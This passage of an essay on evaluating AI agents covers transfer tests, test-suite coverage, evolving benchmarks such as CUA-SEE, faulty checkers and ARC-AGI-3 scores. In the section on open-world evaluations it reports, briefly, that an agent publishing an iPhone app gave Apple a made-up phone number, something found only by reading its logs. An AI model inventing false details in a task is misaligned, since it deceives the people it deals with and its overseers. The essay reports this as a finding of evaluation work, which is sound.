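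When the path was clear, methods designed to generalise, such as GenRL and VariBAD, did well. When there was an obstacle to avoid, most methods solved few of the new tasks, even in a simplified version where only the car's position mattered. So the same shift in position could be easy or hard depending on whether there was an obstacle, and a single L estimated from tasks without obstacles would be a poor guide to tasks with them. But five training tasks is very few, given that CoinRun agents still overfit with thousands of levels. Agents with more practice at avoiding obstacles might have transferred that skill much further.

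Subramanian and colleagues also tried to learn more from each test than whether the agent passed. They trained a neural network on example routes to give each position a value that falls steadily on the way to the goal and is negative at obstacles. They then counted the positions on an agent's route that broke this pattern. These positions can show where the agent went wrong, and methods with fewer of them solved more of the unseen tasks. But the network learned from the same early tasks as the agents, so this check also depends on the network's values remaining accurate as tasks become less like those.

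*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman et al., 2024) tested transfer from random tasks to tasks designed by people. The tasks are two-dimensional physics puzzles built from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The agent must make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping it away from any red ones, which may mean walking, driving or playing pinball, depending on the parts. After training for 5 billion steps on randomly generated levels, agents were tested on 74 hand-made levels in three sizes. They solved most of the small levels and some of the medium ones, but their progress on the large ones was slow and uneven.

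The generator could in principle have produced all 74 levels, so this is still transfer within one task space. Random large levels seemed more likely to be impossible, which would have given agents trained on them less useful practice. The weak results on large levels therefore don't necessarily mean that skills transfer less well as tasks become more complicated.

Matthews and colleagues also tested whether an agent could steer unfamiliar bodies towards a target. It did very well with a car and a thruster-driven body, slightly worse with a snake, and less well with 2,000 randomly assembled bodies, though still better than chance. A tester who tried only the car would have overestimated how general the skill was.

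In one level, Car-Ramp, a car has to back away from its goal to build up enough speed for a jump. Agents trained only on this level never reached the goal in a billion steps. A general agent that had never seen the level solved it about 5% of the time and became reliable with a little extra training. A suite that ran Car-Ramp once would have recorded a failure about 95% of the time and missed the agent's partial ability. Only 2 of the 74 levels became solvable through general training when direct training had failed.

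### Beyond one generator

Transfer to an entirely different game is a harder test, because the controls, menus and physical rules can all change. *SIMA 2* reports results for an agent trained in three research environments and seven commercial games. The agent completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories in Minecraft, which was not one of its training games, while its predecessor, SIMA 1, completed only two kinds of task there.

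The SIMA Team also recruited people who had played other video games but neither Minecraft nor ASKA. On their first attempts, these players succeeded at about 19% of the sampled Minecraft tasks and 32% of the sampled ASKA tasks. The team thinks the agent's ability to handle a new game is approaching that of these players, but cautions against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. The players more often ran out of time, while the agent tended to explore badly.

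Minecraft wasn't completely new to SIMA 2 either, because the agent is built on Gemini, and material about Minecraft is common online. ASKA is a cleaner test because it became available only in June 2024. But general knowledge can't fully explain the agent's success, because two Gemini models without gameplay training succeeded at only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks in the ten training environments. The agent seems to have needed both Gemini's knowledge and the practical skills it learned from other games.

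Training on games also weakened some of the agent's other abilities. Compared with the original Gemini model, its scores fell by 8.4% on a coding benchmark, 15.4% on competition mathematics and 19.5% on difficult science questions. The SIMA Team considers these losses modest. A suite containing only games would have missed them and shown only improvement.

It is hard to say how far the skills transferred, because the smoothness argument needs a distance between tasks and there is no agreed distance between ASKA and SIMA 2's training games. The SIMA Team points out that ASKA calls for many of the same skills, so success there may show that the game is close to the training games rather than that the agent can handle distant ones. The Gunk, a story-driven platform game in which the player clears slime with a suction tool, seems less similar to the training games. SIMA 2 got through its first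 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving instructions, but the team did not measure a success rate comparable with the others.

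## Does generating new tests restore coverage?

Whether new tests help depends on what is wrong with the old suite. A suite is saturated when leading agents reach the top score, so it can't measure further progress. It has poor coverage when agents have abilities that none of its tests would reveal. For an agent whose only skill is keeping one hand on the wall, a single maze is saturated but has perfect competency coverage. A suite on which every agent scores close to zero is far from saturated, but shows almost nothing of what those agents can do. Harder tests fix saturation, but adding them, even in large numbers, improves coverage only if they reveal abilities that the existing tests miss.

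### Fresh samples from the same generator

The easiest method is to draw a new random sample from the current generator for each new agent, which restores probability coverage. Once the hypothetical generator has wind and a time limit, 500 new tasks include both in the right proportions, and no agent can have been trained on those tests.

Agents are harder to compare when each takes a fresh sample of tests. Suppose two agents each pass about 80% of tasks. If each takes its own sample of 500 tests, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of about 5 points. If both take the same 500 tests and their results correlate at 0.8, the margin is about 2.2 points, because a hard sample lowers both scores.

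Rare abilities also remain easy to miss. If one task in 1,000 calls for a certain ability, a sample of 500 has a 39% chance of including such a task. Ten samples together have a 99% chance, but each agent is tested on only one of them. To give every agent the wider coverage, the tester would have to keep all ten samples and run every agent on them, which takes ten times as many runs. More samples also don't help test anything the generator never varies, such as the coin's position in the original CoinRun.

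Secret tests don't prevent every kind of preparation either. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps the tests for official scores on its ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks private. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that developers can get around this secrecy if the public and private tasks are too similar. A model generates more tasks of the same kind, solves them, keeps the solutions that an automatic check confirms, and trains on the reasoning that led to them. After millions of repetitions, nearly every hidden test closely resembles a task in the training data. The Foundation believes that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, perhaps unintentionally. As evidence, it reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour for each number in a puzzle, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colour code. This shows that the model had seen a lot of ARC data, but not how it was trained on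 that data.

A high score after such training is still accurate for that task space, but it doesn't show that the agent can handle unfamiliar puzzles. The Foundation therefore made the private tasks in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones. This tests transfer better but lacks the statistical guarantee of a random sample.

### Tests chosen by a group of policies

In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) chose tests by running a group of policies on them, which brings the method close to the complete evaluation sets of coevolution theory. They trained more than 100 policies on each of four simplified Atari games, then split the strongest into two groups, one to select tests and one to check the selection. Each test is a saved moment in a game, with all later randomness fixed. A policy fails if its game ends within ten steps.

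A test's difficulty is the fraction of the m selecting policies that fail it, except that a test they all fail scores zero because it may be impossible. With 15 policies, a test that 14 fail scores 14/15 ≈ 0.93. To keep the tests varied, the method sorts them into a grid by how much the policies' behavior differs on them and how confident the policies are, then keeps only the hardest test in each cell.

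The selected tests were harder for the 20 checking policies, which had played no part in choosing them. When the candidates came from an existing fuzzer, these policies failed 61% of the selected tests in the submarine game Seaquest, compared with 50% of a set chosen because one particular policy had failed them. Across the four games, the failure rate was 5 to 17 percentage points higher on the selected tests. The grid increased variety most in Space Invaders, where its tests led to about 31 distinct situations each, compared with about 2 for the 2,500 hardest candidates. In Breakout, the grid produced slightly less variety than taking the hardest candidates.

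The number of evaluation runs rises in proportion to the number of policies, since each policy has to play every candidate. Each added policy also brings a smaller benefit. With m policies, the highest possible difficulty score is (m − 1)/m, so a third policy raises it from 0.50 to 0.67, but a twentieth raises it only from 0.947 to 0.950.

This method can improve competency coverage if the policies differ in what they can do. However, Betten and colleagues trained them all with the same algorithm and script, so they may share weaknesses. The difficulty score also favours hard tests over tests that best separate the policies. A test that one policy passes and 14 fail separates 14 pairs of policies, while a test that seven pass and eight fail separates 56.

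A more serious limitation is that the method discards any test that none of its policies can pass. Betten and colleagues reasonably suspect that many of these tests are impossible, but the method can't distinguish those from tests that only a future agent could pass. It would have dropped the tool test in the earlier example, and POET's late courses also seemed impossible when walkers were trained directly on them.

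### Benchmarks that evolve from agents' runs

*Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes CUA-SEE, a system that rewrites a benchmark based on how agents perform on it. It starts from 100 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate desktop programs such as web browsers and spreadsheets. In each round, several agents attempt the tasks, and the system sorts them by whether the agents have mastered them, get differing results or all find them too hard. A language model then writes a successor to each task, and another process writes a program to check the result. Each successor must keep the original's central demand but can change its details or add steps.

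A new task adds coverage only if it fills an empty cell in one of two fixed lists. One list contains operations, each defined by the program, the feature category and the exact action. The other has 35 cells, one for each of seven capabilities (such as precise control or following a procedure) at each of five levels of intensity. Rewording a task, attaching an unrelated feature or using a feature that an earlier task tested adds no coverage.

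| Round | Average score of five agents | Average steps (limit 50) | Operations in the suite | Newly covered operations | Feature categories covered | Capability cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.6 | 19.5 | 127 | – | 12.9% | 68.6% |
| 1 | 60.6 | 27.4 | 235 | 113 | 20.6% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 59.7 | 32.7 | 311 | 101 | 24.4% | 100% |
| 3 | 54.0 | 37.4 | 391 | 80 | 26.6% | 100% |
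| 4 | 47.5 | 39.3 | 464 | 66 | 27.5% | 100% |

The original scores came from OSWorld's own checking programs, so the drop between the original tasks and round 1 partly reflects a change of method. From round 1 to round 4, all five agents' scores fell by 11 to 17 points. Two of them, Qwen-3.7-Plus and GPT-5.5, had no influence on how the tasks evolved, yet their scores fell by 13 and 12 points. This is good evidence that the new tasks weren't merely tailored to the weaknesses of the other three. GPT-5.5 is a less independent check than Qwen, though, because it also wrote the tasks and the checking programs.

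Some of the decline may come from the step limit. Qwen averaged 47.1 steps per task in round 4, so most of its runs must have ended at or near the limit of 50. An agent that could have finished in 60 steps would look the same as one that was making no progress.

The number of operations grew 3.65-fold, so CUA-SEE tests more of the software than the original suite did. But the final suite reaches little more than a quarter of the feature categories in its own list, and each round added fewer new operations than the last. The list of seven capabilities was full by round 2, so the system could not register any new kind of ability after that, whatever its tasks required. Filling the list also doesn't show complete competency coverage, because the researchers chose the capabilities and the experiment didn't establish that agents can have each one without the others.

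CUA-SEE has a separate procedure for examining one agent in detail. If the agent passes a task cleanly, the next task requires more of a chosen capability, and if it fails, the next task requires less. With this procedure, Wang and colleagues found that Gemini-3.5-Flash was good at precise control but struggled to treat many items consistently. The procedure locates the limit of an ability more precisely than a fixed suite can, but agents that take different tests can't be ranked by their raw scores.

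### A few long tasks, judged closely

All these methods need tasks that a program can generate or check. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes supplementing benchmarks with a few long tasks in real settings. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and afterward they read the record of what it did.

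In their first trial, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but needed one avoidable intervention because it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The trial cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on developing the app and the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. Reading the logs also revealed that the agent had given Apple a made-up phone number, which a test that checked only whether the app was published would have missed.

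Open-world evaluations add almost no task or probability coverage, but they can improve competency coverage. They test abilities that appear only over many steps in a messy setting, and people reading the logs can notice behaviour that nobody planned to measure. However, somebody still has to think of the task, and the logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so readers will miss some behaviour.

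One success is also weak evidence of reliability. An agent with a true success rate of only 5% would still succeed on one attempt in twenty, so a tester who sees a single success can't rule out a rate that low with 95% confidence. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that these evaluations can't cleanly rank agents and are hard to reproduce. Repeating one a year later wouldn't give a comparable result, since more information about the task may be online by then.

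### Faulty tests and moving scores

A new test is useful only if its verdict is right. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five established benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected its work, and in 4.7% the task was broken. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. The audit included no runs marked as successes, so it can't show how often checkers accept bad work.

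Searching for hard tests makes this problem worse, because every agent fails a broken test. Suppose 5% of candidate tasks are broken, and agents fail 10% of the sound ones. Keeping only the tasks that agents fail leaves 5 broken tasks for every 9.5 sound ones, so about a third of the new suite will be broken. Betten and colleagues avoid this by requiring at least one policy to pass, but this also discards sound tests that no current policy can pass. CUA-SEE instead has a separate agent construct a correct final state, and confirms that the checker accepts it. This could preserve a task that no tested agent can yet complete, although the correct final state may not be reachable within 50 steps.

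CUA-SEE's checkers agreed with human judgement on 84% of 400 runs by one agent, Kimi-K2.6. Agreement rose from 81% to 89% over the four rounds, so worse checking probably doesn't explain the falling scores. But the checkers can examine only the state each program exposes, and about 7.5% of the requirements went unchecked across the tasks built to test single agents.

Changing the tests also makes it unclear what a change in score means. Suppose last year's agent passed 80% of last year's tests and this year's agent passes 65% of this year's. The new agent may be worse, or the new tests may be harder. If 100 tests appear in both suites, and the old agent passed 75 of them while the new one passes 90, a general decline is very unlikely. If the old agent is still available, running it on the new tests would be even more informative. CUA-SEE keeps the software, the scoring rules and the topic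 of each task from round to round, but not the exact tasks, so a future agent's score on round 5 would not be directly comparable with an old agent's score on round 1.

### ARC-AGI-3 from under 1% to 100%

ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly a carefully made fixed suite can become saturated. It consists of 135 small games on a coloured grid, 25 of them public and the rest in two private sets of 55. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation used it only if at least two finished every level. An agent's score on a level is the ratio of the human baseline to the agent's own number of actions, squared, with a cap slightly above 1, so an agent that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1%.

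When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% (*ARC-AGI-3*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8% on the official setup (The Decoder). Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in September (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% (TecStudio, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026). It did so on an adapted setup and scored 70.3% on the standard one (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

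On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that these two features tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. So scores on a fixed suite are comparable only if the software around the model is also fixed. ARC Prize now reports both results because the standard setup compares models under equal conditions, while the adapted setup shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it.

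The useful life of the suite also depends on the setup. On the adapted one, GPT-6 Astra had already reached 99.9% in September, about six months after launch. On the standard one, the suite still separated the leading models in December, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon at 49.8%, as Faisal reports. The launch scores had been too close to zero to say much about differences between models. CUA-SEE includes a measure that captures both extremes. If a group of agents averages a score of p on a task, the task's informativeness is

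4p(1 − p)

This is 1 when p is 0.5, 0.02 when p is 0.005, and 0 when every agent gets full marks. It measures how well a test can separate agents, not coverage. A suite of 100 copies of one task with p = 0.5 would get the best possible value.

The result gives some support to the counterargument to premise 4. The Foundation tried to make each game require something new. It considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Yet a single model, GPT-6 Astra, learned them all, and ARC Prize describes it turning each unfamiliar game into a compact set of symbolic rules. On the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Its ability to work out rules by experiment seems to have carried over to games whose solutions shared little code.

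The score doesn't show whether the model has or lacks abilities outside this format. The games use no language, involve no chance and wait for the player to move, so they can't test how an agent negotiates, copes with random events or acts under time pressure. ARC Prize calls the scope tightly bounded and doesn't treat the result as proof of general intelligence. Even within the format, a model that solved all 55 games could still fail about 5% of new ones, if the 55 were a random sample. The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that call for new ideas. Low scores on it would show that the new suite isn't saturated, but not how much it covers.

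### Keeping a fixed suite beside a changing one

Fixed suites are still worth keeping. Kapoor and colleagues, who want evaluation to become more open, still value benchmarks as a shared target for researchers. Researchers can use changing suites to find new abilities and fixed ones to track whether an agent has got better or worse at old tasks. Tracking old tasks matters because agents can lose abilities during training, as the hide-and-seek agents and SIMA 2 did.

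A suite that always moves towards harder tasks can easily drop the tests that would reveal such losses. CUA-SEE's records list 487 operations covered in at least one round, but the round 4 suite includes only 464. The two counts come from slightly different stages, so the gap of 23 is approximate, but some operations have probably been dropped. If agents got worse at those, the latest scores wouldn't show it.

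The fixed part can be small. A tester with 500 runs available might spend 100 on tests that never change and 400 on fresh ones. For an agent that passes about 80% of tasks, the 400 fresh tests would give a margin of error of about 3.9 points, compared with 3.5 if all 500 were fresh. The tester needs to keep the 100 fixed tests secret and run them with the same surrounding software for every agent. They should include easy tasks that every current agent passes, because a later agent may fail one.
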